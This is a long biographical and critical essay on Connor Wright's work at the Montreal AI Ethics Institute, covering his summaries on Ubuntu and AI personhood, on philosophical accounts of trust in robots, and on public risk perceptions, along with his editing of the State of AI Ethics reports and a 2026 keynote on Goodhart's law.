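# Connor Wright: career and work at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

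## From philosophy student to institute researcher, 2020

Connor Wright is director of partnerships at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit that explains AI ethics to the public. He co-edited the 2025 and 2026 volumes of its State of AI Ethics Report. AI ethics is the study of how AI systems affect people and society, and how people ought to build, use and govern them. Wright published his first pieces for the institute in July 2020, when he was a third-year philosophy student at the University of Exeter in England.

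Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) in 2018. Gupta, who also worked as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, died in 2024. According to the institute's *About* page, its purpose is "democratizing AI ethics literacy", which means giving citizens, policymakers and industry leaders enough knowledge to shape how AI affects society. Donations and sponsored content fund the institute, and its publications are free. Its staff say they can write "unsexy content like summaries of research papers" because they don't have to compete for clicks.

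Wright came to the institute by writing these research summaries. At MAIEI, a research summary is a short, plain-language account of someone else's paper, signed by the summary's writer. In mid-2020, each one opened with a "mini-summary" of a paragraph or two, followed by a fuller account and a link to the original. Many of the writers had their main occupation elsewhere. In late June, the institute posted summaries by a doctoral student in media psychology, a physicist working towards a master's degree and a director at a consulting firm. One contributor in late July belonged to the institute's learning community, a reading group open to outsiders. In *AI Ethics #12*, a June 2020 issue of the institute's newsletter, the staff invited anyone with an informed opinion on AI and society to pitch a guest post. An undergraduate interested in ethics was not unusual among these contributors. The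 bylines don't show whether the institute paid them.

The summaries also appeared in the State of AI Ethics Report. The first volume, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (Gupta, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2020), gathered material from the weekly newsletter and the institute's continuing research. By the October volume, the editors had settled on nine themed chapters, most with opening remarks, long research summaries under "Go Deep" and brief digests of press articles under "Go Wide". Six volumes came out between June 2020 and February 2022. The seventh came out only in November 2025, and the institute then called for contributors to an eighth, dated 2026.

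### Dating his arrival

On 18 July 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute posted two summaries by Wright, one of a paper on the African philosophy of Ubuntu and one of *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* by Brent Mittelstadt. Both bylines describe him as "a 3rd year Philosophy student at the University of Exeter". The first report, which went online on 25 June, does not list him among its nine authors. His name is also absent from the site's entries for 28 and 29 June and from the earlier July entries in the institute's *Public Policy* archive, which go back to 12 July. This suggests he started in mid-July, but no document gives the day. The institute posted at least five items on 18 July, so the posting date does not establish when he wrote the two summaries.

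His first title is a little harder to date. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute was still introducing him as a third-year student on 13 September. Eight days later, it called him "our researcher Connor Wright" above a summary on teaching AI ethics through science fiction. He may have been appointed between those dates.

In July, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute introduced Wright's colleague Alexandrine Royer only by her job at a foundation, but on 14 September it also called her "our researcher" at the start of one of her summaries. Mid-September may therefore mark a new style of byline as much as a round of appointments. Wright certainly held the title by 21 September, and the institute's report *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* lists him as a researcher in a team of fifteen.

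### The Ubuntu summary

The more ambitious of Wright's two July pieces is his *Research summary* (2020) of *From Rationality to Relationality*, a discussion paper that Sabelo Mhlambi wrote for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. Mhlambi, a technologist and a fellow of the center from 2018 to 2020, starts by asking what makes someone a person. The dominant Western answer has been reason. Mhlambi argues that the builders of AI inherited this answer, and he contrasts it with Ubuntu, a Sub-Saharan African philosophy in which someone is a person through relations with others and service to a community.

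Wright begins with the word "Ubuntu", taking from Mhlambi that "ubu" indicates a state of being and becoming, while "ntu" evokes the continuous process of becoming a person. On this view, human beings start out incomplete and become persons by serving their community. Wright therefore distinguishes rationality, a quality that an individual has, from personhood, which in Ubuntu is a state that someone has to keep up. The rest of his account depends on this distinction.

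Personhood has to be maintained, so it can also be lost. It is judged by a person's conduct towards three interdependent pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who harms the community by damaging one of these becomes "Akumu-Ntu lowo", not a person, though still biologically a human being. Wright's example is algorithmic bias that marginalises certain communities. He adds that the offender can regain personhood, but he doesn't explain how. By the logic of his account, it would take renewed service, judged against the same pillars.

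Wright then applies the test to machines. An AI system could count as a person only by serving the community around it, and it would lose that standing if it conducted surveillance, which destroys privacy and with it human dignity. Reducing people to data points also does harm, because it cuts them off from one another. Those who govern AI should therefore judge it by its effects on the whole web of relations, including the environment and marginalised groups, rather than by how well it reasons.

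Wright applies the argument to politics through two practices, surveillance capitalism and predictive policing. He defines surveillance capitalism as observing as much human behaviour as possible in order to predict and then manipulate it. In predictive policing, the police treat people as sets of data points detached from their community. He writes that both the individual and the whole lose out when they are separated.

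Data coloniality is the use of data to define new social relations that are extractive, as colonial ones were. Wright compares it to the Industrial Revolution, which sent Britain in search of new markets, and to colonisers in southern Africa, who created a demand for technology in the name of progress. Companies that have surplus data, and algorithms that need more, now look for new people to collect it from and justify this in the name of computing. Wright warns that if nobody checks these companies, marginalised communities will suffer again, partly because large technology companies employ too few people from those communities to understand their experience.

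Wright's account is very faithful to Mhlambi's central claim. *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a notice of the paper by the Berkman Klein Center, another Harvard center, gives the same thesis, that the harms of AI, and especially of automated decision-making, are fundamentally violations of relational personhood.

Wright covers the history less well, mentioning it in his mini-summary but saying little about it afterwards. In the abstract, which The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality* reprints, Mhlambi argues that the rational standard of personhood "has always been marked by contradictions, exclusions, and inequality". He said more bluntly in a February 2021 interview, BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, that Europeans used the idea of the rational European to deny that Africans and indigenous people were rational, and so to justify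 subjugating them. AI systems then learn from the records of the societies that resulted, and their apparent rationality hides that they are copying old discrimination. A reader who had only Wright's version would think the trouble with rationality is its individualism, but Mhlambi also objects that powerful people never applied the standard honestly.

Wright's account also has smaller gaps. He announces five critiques of AI and a sketch of an "Ubuntu internet", but his full summary sets out neither. *Digital technology for people* (2025) lists some of Mhlambi's critiques, including the exclusion of marginalised people from design and designers' habit of seeing technology as neutral. Wright also translates the maxim "Umu-Ntu ngumu-Ntu nga ba-Ntu" as "a person is a person", omitting "through other people", the part that makes it a statement of Ubuntu.

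Wright argues for his own view in the closing paragraph, writing that "It's time to embrace the Ntu part of Ubuntu" and to immerse AI in the human community. Elsewhere it is harder to tell his views from Mhlambi's. He gives page references to Mhlambi only for the meanings of words and for the maxim, and the summary lacks the final part, "Between the lines", that later MAIEI summaries reserve for the summariser's comments. Wright still listed Ubuntu among his interests in 2022.

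### Does Ubuntu leave room for the individual?

In a 2011 article, Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, addressed the standard complaints against Ubuntu as a public morality. Critics say that it is too vague, neglects individual freedom, and suits small traditional communities better than a modern industrial society.

The objection about freedom is the strongest one against Wright's version of the argument. If personhood depends on good service, a dissenter who disturbs social harmony may lose the standing that ought to protect dissenters. A government could also defend mass surveillance as a means to harmony, which is the opposite of what Mhlambi and Wright want. Wright does say that humans have liberty in their choices, but he means that they are able to act well or badly, which gives them no claim against the community.

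Metz replies that human beings have dignity because of their *capacity* for community, which he understands as the capacity to identify with others and show solidarity with them. Someone who behaves badly still has this capacity and so keeps their dignity. Metz derives from this a basis for human rights and an explicit place for individual liberty. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly answers the worry that Ubuntu clashes with the Kantian idea of autonomy by arguing that human nature is inviolable because of its capacity for harmonious relationships.

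This is a good reply, but it protects people through something they cannot lose by misconduct, and in Wright's summary they can lose personhood that way. Anyone who wants both needs two notions, a dignity that everyone keeps and a personhood that people earn. Wright comes close when he remarks that the offender remains a person biologically, but he attaches no rights to this, so the objection still applies to his version.

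Wright concludes that people would come to see AI "as a person in terms of its duties to the community". Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022) defend this idea, arguing that an Ubuntu ethic gives moral standing to Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, because of her relational qualities and social virtues. But Klara is fictional, and Ishiguro could give her any inner life he chose. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, considers real chatbots and describes them as machines that simulate human social life without sharing in it. If Naidoo is right, useful service alone would not make a chatbot a person. Mhlambi himself, in the BU Today interview, put the duty to the community on technology companies.

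Vagueness is a problem too. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in writing on Ubuntu and AI: an author lists the harms of AI and presents Ubuntu as the counterweight without showing how it changes the analysis. Wright's summary partly fits this pattern, because it explains why surveillance would be wrong under Ubuntu but gives regulators no procedure to follow. Mhlambi had offered the beginnings of one two months earlier, in an interview that the Berkman Klein Center excerpted. He said that building AI under Ubuntu would often be slow because it takes time to look for fairness and consensus.

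### What else he read in 2020

The October report included the Ubuntu summary in its chapter on humans and AI, which brought it to a wider audience. In her foreword, Danit Gal, a technology advisor at the United Nations, pointed out a weakness that MAIEI's reports shared with most work in AI ethics, which was that they were "mostly Western-focused". Wright's piece and a summary of a paper on decolonial theory were among the exceptions.

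His other summaries that year were far from the philosophy of personhood. After facial recognition and science fiction, he covered a policy brief on AI in United States federal agencies, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute posted on 28 September, and then privacy and security in machine learning, in a summary the institute published on 2 November. He read widely, and much of what he read concerned what governments and companies do with data about people.

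Wright's early prose reads like a student's. He tells the reader what he will "endeavour to explain" and writes long sentences. He is generous about the work he writes about, calling Mhlambi's paper "full of facts, realisations, and food for thought" and the facial recognition guide "interactive and well-worded". In the Ubuntu piece, he explains an unfamiliar idea with sympathy and raises no objection to it.

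## Partnerships manager and writer on trust in AI, 2021 to 2022

Wright became the institute's partnerships manager in the winter of 2020 to 2021. On 24 November 2020, the institute posted his *Bridging the Gap Between AI and the Public* (2020), the transcript of a talk he gave at a youth TEDx event in Exeter. The byline described him as a researcher at the institute and a research intern at the company FairlyAI. He was listed as partnerships manager in the team list of the institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), and he still had that title in its *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), dated April. He changed roles within about ten weeks of the November byline, unless it was already out of date.

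According to a short biography in the January report, Wright's job was to work "with organizations from all over the world" on public consultations and other events about AI ethics. The biography does not name these organisations. It says he had earlier been a facilitator at academic conferences of the European Association for International Education.

He kept writing alongside the new job. Volume 4 contains three of his research summaries, on AI in sport, privacy and big data, and governance by algorithms. For the January report he wrote the opening remarks to the chapter on privacy, arguing that the pandemic had made people used to losing control of their data. He thought developers had made privacy a low priority, partly because new technology was urgently needed and partly for profit. He proposed giving ordinary people information they could find and understand. Passengers at United States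 border crossings, for instance, had been told little about where facial recognition was in use and did not know what happened to their data afterwards.

The January report also reprints his 2020 summary of a British guide to facial recognition. In it, Wright mistakenly writes that the Supreme Court found the South Wales Police's use of the technology lawful and that the Court of Appeal then overruled it. The first ruling came from the High Court, and the Court of Appeal ranks below the Supreme Court. He is better at conveying the guide's warning that even ten million images will not rid a system of bias if the faces in them are too alike.

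### The Volume 6 biography

In February 2022 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) published Volume 6 of its report. Wright introduced the second chapter, "Analysis of the AI Ecosystem". A fuller biography after his introduction describes him as a philosophy student at Exeter who had spoken on panels about facial recognition and education after the pandemic. He was then working on the relationship between AI and anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that may lack them. His "main passion" was the connection between AI and Ubuntu, an interest he traced to his upbringing in South Africa. He had returned to Ubuntu three months earlier in his *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics* (2021), a summary of a talk by Thaddeus Metz.

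The biography does not establish when Wright graduated. He was already a third-year student in July 2020, and most first degrees in England take three or four years. He may have finished in 2021 without anyone updating the text, or he may have taken longer. An undated staff page of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also lists him as a student at Exeter. The page must be later than April 2021, because it lists as former staff several people who were still on the team in Volume 4, but its description of him may also be out of date. It lists five staff, including Wright, compared with ten in Volume 4.

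In his introduction to the chapter, Wright argues that AI ethics "does not exist in a vacuum" and has to draw on many disciplines and on people at every level of a company. He says managers need to hear from the employees closest to a product, and an employee who works on automated hiring should be able to explain why the company is building it. He also warns against the "broken part fallacy", the belief that repairing one faulty part will solve a problem when the whole system produced the fault. He says a company should ask how the broken part got there before looking for it.

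In this account, the AI ethicist puts theory into practice and is at times the "only person saying no", even when a project is profitable or has already launched. Nobody can foresee every consequence, and some unintended ones are welcome, such as the dolphins that swam into Venice during the lockdown of March 2021. Wright therefore wants many people involved and repeats the idea from his TEDx talk that members of the public should become authors of the AI story.

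An ethicist who objects to a profitable product needs the power to stop it, but Wright doesn't suggest how they would get it. His example of a product withdrawn after launch is Facebook's facial recognition system, which the company chose to shut down. Hearing from more people would help a company notice problems, but somebody still has to decide when those people disagree.

### What the public thinks

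On 30 November 2021 the institute posted Wright's *Risk and Trust Perceptions of the Public of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2021), a summary of a British study of what the public thinks of AI. Wright reports the main findings but gives no sample sizes and almost no figures. Both are in the original paper of the same title by Crockett, Garratt and colleagues (2020).

The researchers held a debate at the Museum of Science and Industry in Manchester in October 2019 and repeated it with students at Manchester Metropolitan University that December. Fifty-four museum visitors and 25 students took part. For each topic, a researcher showed a news story about a use of AI and led a discussion. Participants then wrote down whether they would trust the system and rated the risk from 0 to 10. They also rated ten general statements about AI on a five-point scale.

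Trust in AI varied greatly with the task. Most respondents would trust it to filter malicious email (74% of museum visitors and 90% of students). But none of the visitors and only 10% of the students would trust an automated message from their boss asking them to deposit money. More students (52%) than visitors (37%) would trust their safety to a driverless car that had passed a "digital MOT", a check against hacking named after Britain's annual vehicle test.

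Wright correctly reports that the students saw as much risk as the visitors did, or more. Crockett and colleagues found a statistically significant gap on four of the ten risk questions. For example, the median score for the risk of trusting an automated diagnosis from a medical image was 5 among visitors and 7 among students. For the risk of following instructions from a voice they trusted, the medians were 6.5 and 9.

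These results are weak. Ten tests have a fair chance of producing a difference by luck, and none of the four gaps would be significant after the simplest correction for this, which requires a p-value below 0.005. The smallest was 0.0067. The students' percentages also fit 21 answers, not 25, and the two groups probably differed in age and background as well as in what they knew about computers.

The study's results contain a tension that Wright doesn't mention. Both groups strongly agreed that teaching people how AI works would build trust, yet the students, who presumably knew more, tended to see more risk. Education may make people more discerning about AI without making them trust it more. That would suit Wright, who wanted the public to be able to judge AI and resist misinformation about it.

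He calls this ability "civic competency", which was also a theme of the institute's. Gupta had given a TEDx talk called *Civic Competence Against the Invisible Hand of AI*. Wright writes that everyone can "bring something to the AI table" and that the survey data clearly demonstrate this, but a survey of opinions cannot show whether following them would improve a system. The visitors' written comments are better evidence for his claim. One warned against becoming a society that doesn't check or understand what AI produces.

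In his own comments, under the heading "Between the lines", Wright calls the public a key stakeholder. He also argues that developers must keep monitoring their systems, because no system can be assumed to work equally well for the whole population. He introduces this last point with "I hold", but Crockett and colleagues had already said much the same, warning that one model may not suit everyone and that a model can become biased as it continues to learn.

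### The "Welcome to AI" talk

Nine days later the institute published Wright's *Welcome to AI* (2021), his account of an introductory talk to the Montreal Integrity Network. Gupta recommended it to readers new to the field in Volume 6, which reprints it. Wright explains machine learning with pictures of cats. A person tells the algorithm which features matter, such as whiskers, and its predictions improve as it receives more photographs. In deep learning the algorithm finds the features itself. Wright's example is a system that works out which Krispy Kreme doughnut is the most popular in the world.

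This is a helpful way to introduce the difference, but Wright's next claim, that machine learning needs labelled data and deep learning uses unlabelled data, is too simple. Engineers also train many deep learning systems on labelled pictures, and the systems learn on their own which features go with each label.

Wright defines AI bias as the systematic prioritisation of arbitrary characteristics in a way that leads to unfair outcomes. He offers several measures of fairness. A developer might aim for equal rates of false positives across groups, equal rates of false negatives, or as few mistakes as possible on the group that the system serves worst. He doesn't mention that these measures can conflict and that a developer may have to choose between them.

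The part on facial recognition contains his first substantial remarks on trust. He complains that questioning a decision made by technology has become a kind of "malpractice". People defer to machines because machines are often more accurate, but "statistical accuracy is different to contextual accuracy". A system may do well on clear photographs but badly in a busy street, or on faces unlike those in its training data. Consent doesn't show that people trust the technology either. As with website cookies, accepting facial recognition is easier than refusing and holding everyone up.

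Wright concludes that technology has shown that people can trust it, but that it "must also warrant the trust". The second claim seems to add little to the first. The most charitable reading is that a technology's good record shows people *can* depend on it, but they still need a reason to do so in a particular case. Wright needed to explain what trust is to develop the point further.

### Coeckelbergh's two accounts of trust

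Wright's *Can we trust robots?*, which the institute posted on 11 February 2022, summarizes a paper by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and sets out two ways of thinking about trust.

On the contractarian-individualist account, individuals exist first and then establish relationships of trust. To trust someone is to place a responsibility on them. If a woman asks her neighbour to feed the cat and he agrees, she predicts that he will do it, and he also owes it to her.

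In the social-phenomenological account, people are born into a "basic confidence" that is already part of social life, and they do not normally decide to trust. They only sometimes step back into "trust assessment" and ask whether someone deserves their trust. On this account, the woman trusted her neighbour before she asked him for anything, and she would notice this trust only if something went wrong.

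Wright then lists three things that people must presuppose to trust someone. The person must be able to use language, especially the moral language that trust involves. Both parties must also be free and have social relations with each other. Applying these conditions to AI, he asks whether it can use moral language, whether it is free and whether it belongs to the "social tissue". He leaves all three questions open, saying that the answers vary, especially by culture.

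So far the ideas are mainly Coeckelbergh's, including the point that norms of trust depend on where someone grows up. Wright also draws on his own reading and usually says so. He uses "From my readings" to introduce Simpson's remark that trust pushes other considerations aside once someone mentions it. He credits Meinert with the observation that people in Uganda start from distrust, and Kitano with the view that Japanese culture is more open to admitting technology into its kinship. He gives no source for the next sentence, in which trusting robots "boils down to a balancing act". It reads like his own conclusion, though a reader could easily take it for Coeckelbergh's.

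The appeal to culture supports less than Wright suggests. If people in Japan readily accept robots, that shows who is likely to trust a robot, but not whether the robot is free or can make a promise, and a robot's freedom does not depend on the country it is in.

Wright gives his own opinion under "Between the lines". Coeckelbergh uses the term "quasi-trust" for trust that rests on qualities such as a robot's appearance, and Wright "fully" agrees with the label. He argues that full trust requires examining the AI more deeply and reflecting on the power of trust itself. He thinks the ethical "baggage" of trust is useful because it can stop people from giving trust too easily. He then compares AI to a sword that people should wield only after proper training, as he did in his "Welcome to AI" talk.

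This is sensible advice, but it fits the individualist account, in which people examine a machine and then decide whether to trust it, better than the social account, which Coeckelbergh mainly defends. On the social account, people often trust technology before they have examined anything. Wright doesn't say which account he prefers. His interest in Ubuntu, which also puts relations before individuals, might have led him to the social one, but he doesn't draw the connection.

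### Ryan's objection

The philosopher Mark Ryan rejects quasi-trust. His *In AI We Trust* (2020) is a reply to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for people to be able to trust AI, including the technology itself. Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.

Wright begins with what it takes for one person to trust another to do something. The first must be confident that the other will do it, believe the other is competent, and be vulnerable if the other fails. AI can meet all of these conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, may be confident in a competent system and vulnerable if it fails.

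But Ryan says trust also involves the possibility of betrayal. People waiting for a broken lift are disappointed, though it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Trust differs because it depends on the trusted person's motive. On an affective account, that person acts out of goodwill, while on a normative account they act out of commitment and can be held responsible if they fail. AI feels no goodwill and cannot answer for what it does, so it does not qualify for trust on either account.

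That leaves the rational account, on which trust is a prediction that someone will perform, whatever their motive. AI meets this definition, but Ryan denies that it describes trust. He borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. The employer's staff can rely on him, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy.

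Ryan's argument depends largely on whether he can justify setting aside the rational account of trust. His best reason is that people sometimes trust others despite their record, as when they make peace with an enemy who has broken earlier agreements. This shows that trust can be more than prediction, but it doesn't show that confidence based on a good record is never trust. For example, someone who says they trust their brakes is not obviously misusing the word.

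Ryan worries that if people call AI trustworthy, they may start to blame the machine when it does harm and excuse its makers. He imagines a car manufacturer that denies responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. This concern holds even if he is wrong about whether the word applies to AI. He argues that people should trust the company and its staff but merely rely on the software. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, but his reasons don't depend on that limit, because a system that can do many things might still have no feelings and be unable to take responsibility for its actions.

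Wright agrees with Ryan that trust is more than a deeper form of reliance, and both want people to be careful with machines that seem human. They disagree about whether a closer look at an AI could justify full trust. Wright thinks it might, while Ryan holds that it could only ever establish that the system is reliable, because an AI has no goodwill or commitment. Wright would have to say what besides reliability a closer look might reveal, and the obvious candidates are the three conditions he left as open questions.

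Ryan and Wright also interpret quasi-trust differently. Ryan quotes Coeckelbergh as saying that robots may contribute to it in so far as they appear as "quasi-others or social others". Ryan reads this as permission to trust machines and calls the result misplaced trust, while Wright reads the same term as a warning. Ryan's reading is closer to what Coeckelbergh meant, so the view Wright fully agrees with is partly his own, more cautious version of Coeckelbergh's.

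The institute had already published a summary of Ryan's *In AI We Trust*, in which Pedeferri (2021) preferred to answer "not yet" where Ryan had answered no. Pedeferri wrote that a conscious AI might one day change the answer, though consciousness alone would not make it a moral agent. Wright doesn't mention Ryan or Pedeferri in his own summary, but his position is nearer to Pedeferri's, since he too allows for full trust in a machine.

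### Chatbots that sound human

Wright's signed remarks on anthropomorphism from this period are brief, although his biography lists it as his current work. Volume 6 includes a summary of the paper *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, but the table of contents doesn't name the summariser. Wright's clearest statement on the subject is in the "Welcome to AI" talk, where he asks what makes a good chatbot.

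Part of his answer is to balance "anthropomorphism and truth". A chatbot that asks for the customer's name will sound more natural and keep the customer engaged, but the company should not make it so humanlike that customers mistake it for a person. Wright also wants the chatbot to cope with typing errors and colloquial language, and to hand over quickly to a human agent when it cannot.

His line is reasonable, and it resembles California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, which he mentions later in the talk. The act forbids companies from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. But disclosing that a bot is a machine does not remove the problem that Wright raised two months later. A customer may know that she is talking to software and still trust it more because it used her name, which is trust based on appearance. Wright had recommended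 this technique in his talk as good design.

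## Director of partnerships and report editor, 2023 to 2026

By November 2025 Connor Wright was the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's director of partnerships and one of three editors of its revived State of AI Ethics Report. His education and outside work before then are harder to establish. The main source is an undated profile, *Connor Wright*, on The Org, a website that publishes organisation charts.

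According to this profile, Wright has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of Exeter and a master's in AI Ethics and Society from the University of Cambridge. The institute's biographies are consistent with the Exeter degree, but only the profile mentions the Cambridge one. It gives no dates, though Wright presumably went to Cambridge after Exeter, where the institute still listed him in February 2022. The profile also mentions study in Spain, which might explain why his first degree seems to have taken more than three years.

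The Org is also the only source for two of Wright's outside roles. He was a curator at Micromega, where he managed selections of AI resources, and a project leader at BLM Action For Change, where he worked on educational initiatives.

The profile gives him two titles at the institute, director of partnerships in the heading and partnerships manager in the text below. Probably someone updated the heading and left the text alone. If so, he was still a manager when someone wrote the text, which already mentions his Cambridge degree, and he was promoted later. But an inconsistent web page is weak evidence. The institute's own documents date the change more reliably, to between April 2021, when it called him partnerships manager, and November 2025, when it published *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*. The list of editors on that report's web page calls him director.

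It is also unclear which partnerships he arranged. In March 2025 the institute began a newsletter series on AI policy with a research centre at Purdue University, where students analyse laws and other policy documents. The institute also produced Volume 7 with Kairoi, an AI governance consultancy. Both are the kind of arrangement Wright's title suggests, but the partners' roles don't show what his was.

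### The report's pause and return

The institute published no State of AI Ethics Report between February 2022 and November 2025. Abhishek Gupta died on 30 September 2024, aged 31. In the foreword to *The State of AI Ethics Volume 7* (2025), his co-founder Renjie Butalid writes that Gupta's death brought him back to lead the organisation. Butalid had been building a start-up in digital assets and risk management. He dedicated the volume to Gupta's memory.

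Gupta's death explains the report's return better than its pause, which began more than two and a half years before he died. The institute announced the return in its newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief #172* (2025), but gave no reason for the gap. Its staff had reviewed more than 800 pieces on their website and concluded that people working on responsible AI in different sectors rarely learned from one another. ChatGPT had also changed the field since Volume 6, and schools and hospitals were now using systems that the earlier reports had barely covered. The staff wanted practical examples that others could copy, as well as "quiet failures" that had never made the news.

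They called the revived report a tribute to Gupta and promised a new one every year. The institute was also trying to become financially sustainable, so it invited companies and foundations to sponsor the report or collaborate on case studies, while keeping the report free to read.

### Volume 7 and its idea of participation

Volume 7, *AI at the Crossroads*, appeared on 4 November 2025. It has 17 chapters and 48 essays by 58 contributors, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's press release (2025). The institute's web page lists five people as "Editors", including its marketing director and a designer, but the recommended citation for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 7)* lists only Butalid, Wright and Kherroubi Garcia (2025). In the foreword, Butalid thanks only Wright and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, the founder of Kairoi, as co-editors.

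The new volume replaces research summaries with pieces by practitioners and campaigners about their own work. Its five parts begin with governance and social justice, move on to uses in particular sectors, and end with emerging technologies and collective action. The editors use the phrase "Community-Centered Solutions" in the subtitle to mean responses to AI from the people who have to live with it.

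Butalid explains in the foreword why such people need a report. He argues that those who build AI and those whose lives it affects live in separate worlds, and that the separation is structural. His best example is the 30-day public consultation. A charity and a company formally have the same opportunity to comment, but the charity has to volunteer its expertise at short notice, while the company can send a policy team that it already pays.

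This changes the purpose of AI literacy. Butalid's "civic competence" is more political than the "civic competency" Wright wrote about in 2021. It includes knowing when a government is making policy and how to be heard while it does. Someone may understand a hiring algorithm and still have no say in whether an employer uses it. Butalid points to municipal experiments, data cooperatives and Indigenous control of data as ways to give people a say. He writes that they "work" but gives no evidence in the foreword.

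He calls the report "a state of AI ethics" rather than the definitive one, and admits that some regions remain underrepresented.

Wright seems to have edited the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 7)* without writing an essay for it. The report's entry in the Zenodo research archive lists Butalid and Kherroubi Garcia among the contributing researchers, but not Wright. The source for his views on the volume is therefore an article he and two colleagues signed to promote it.

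### The article on people and investment

The article appeared as sponsored content on the website Innovating Canada, in a 2025 series on the future of AI. In *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*, Wright, Kherroubi Garcia and Baritugo (2025) complain that conversations about AI move from one billion-dollar investment to the next and rarely consider how the money affects people's communities and livelihoods. They want to know how AI changes a voice actor's working day, how students are coping with language models, and why medical unions are trying to regain control over AI in healthcare, rather than where the AI revolution will go next.

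Voice acting is their most convincing case. A company with recordings of an actor can use AI to produce new speech in the same voice without asking or paying the actor. ACTRA, the Canadian performers' union, had recently agreed on protections covering consent, compensation and control. The voice actor Amanda Silvera proposes a framework for licensing a person's voice or likeness and monitoring its later use.

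The two approaches would have to support each other. Consent means little if an actor who refuses loses the job, and a union can change that by bargaining for everyone at once. But a union agreement binds only the employers who sign it. If a stranger copies an actor's voice from the internet, the actor needs something closer to Silvera's monitoring, along with a law or contract to enforce. Wright and colleagues present both approaches but don't discuss how they fit together.

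On education, they turn to Tamas Makany and Ivy Seow of Singapore Management University, who warn professors against letting students outsource critical thinking to AI. Makany and Seow recommend a classroom culture that encourages curiosity and treats mistakes as part of learning. This is plausible, because a student who expects to lose marks for every error has a strong reason to hand in a machine's polished answer. In another Volume 7 essay, the philosopher Marianna Ganapini describes how people who delegate their thinking to AI could become worse at spotting its mistakes and so depend on it more.

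But the article's question was how students were finding the change, and the answer comes from two staff members at a university. The question about medical unions goes unanswered. These failings would be small in a short promotional piece, but they matter more here because the article's whole complaint is that people affected by AI go unheard.

The third case is Indigenous governance. Denise Williams, a member of the Cowichan Tribes and former head of the First Nations Technology Council, applies seven-generation thinking to AI, which means honouring past generations and considering future ones. At any stage of a system's life, she would ask how it will affect "our languages, lands, and grandchildren", which stories it will amplify or erase, and what future generations will inherit from its design.

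These questions would change some decisions. If a translation system works well in English but badly in an Indigenous language, a company might reasonably count it as a success because most of its customers speak English. Under Williams's first question, the company would also have to consider whether the system gives young people another reason to stop using the Indigenous language. That harm might take decades to appear, long after any ordinary product review.

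Williams's three questions don't settle who may answer them, so a company could put them to itself and be satisfied with its replies. They would have more force if a First Nation could refuse a system or withdraw its data. Wright and colleagues call Indigenous perspectives essential to AI governance but do not mention any such power. They argue that Canada should listen because it otherwise risks "losing the nation's very essence". This is an odd reason, since Indigenous peoples have a claim to govern what affects them whether or not this preserves something essential about Canada.

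The article also covers investment less than its opening leads readers to expect. Its cases are about the effects of using AI, and none traces how a particular investment affected people. The closest is an essay on AI in Alberta's oil industry, in which Ryan Burns and Eliot Tretter call for a move to other fuels that harms workers as little as possible. Wright shares responsibility for the article with two co-signatories, one of them the institute's marketing director, and nothing shows who wrote which part.

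### The Montreal keynote

In May 2026 Wright gave a talk in Montreal to the leaders of creative agencies, the firms that make advertising and other marketing. He wrote it up in a signed column, *Keynote at MISSION Hubs Forum2026, Montreal* (Wright, 2026), which the institute published on 26 May. The column dates the event to both 11 and 12 May. Either date is possible, because the forum lasted three days according to *We don’t (always) need a faster horse…*, an account by its organisers, MISSION.

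Wright's theme was Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a company might track whether its staff make good use of AI by counting tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model processes. At first the count may be informative, since people who find AI useful will use it more. Once managers reward a high count, employees can raise it by giving the model pointless work, so the count is no longer a good measure of whether AI is helping.

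The practice is called "tokenmaxxing", and Wright associates it with the language-learning company Duolingo's first attempt to put AI at the centre of its work. He writes that employees feared for their jobs if they didn't use AI, even where it didn't help them. Duolingo later looked instead for places where AI would make a difference, an approach Wright calls "outcomemaxxing".

He is right about tokenmaxxing, and outcomemaxxing is an improvement. But the law still applies to outcomemaxxing, because a company has to measure outcomes somehow. An agency that rewards staff for the number of campaigns they finish may get more campaigns and worse ones. The remedy is to use several measures and to have someone with good judgment regularly review the work itself.

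Wright's other main example is the payments company Klarna, which he says fired 700 support staff in favour of AI agents and then hired them back as gig workers when customers became frustrated. The figure is doubtful, because Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, not that it had dismissed 700 people. Klarna did later return to recruiting humans for customer service, so the broad lesson still holds.

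It is less clear that Klarna's case illustrates Goodhart's law. A company that cuts costs and annoys its customers may simply have made a bad decision. The law would apply if Klarna had judged its service by a measure such as the time taken to close a query, and the AI had improved that measure while leaving customers unhappy, but Wright doesn't say that this happened. In his overall argument, the law can apply to almost any adoption of AI without adequate governance, which is so broad that the law then means only poor planning.

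Wright tells agencies to ask "why?" and not just "how?" because a manager who begins with "how?" has already accepted that the company will use AI. Asking whether it should is his answer to the belief that technology has already fixed the future. He had made a similar point about automated hiring in Volume 6.

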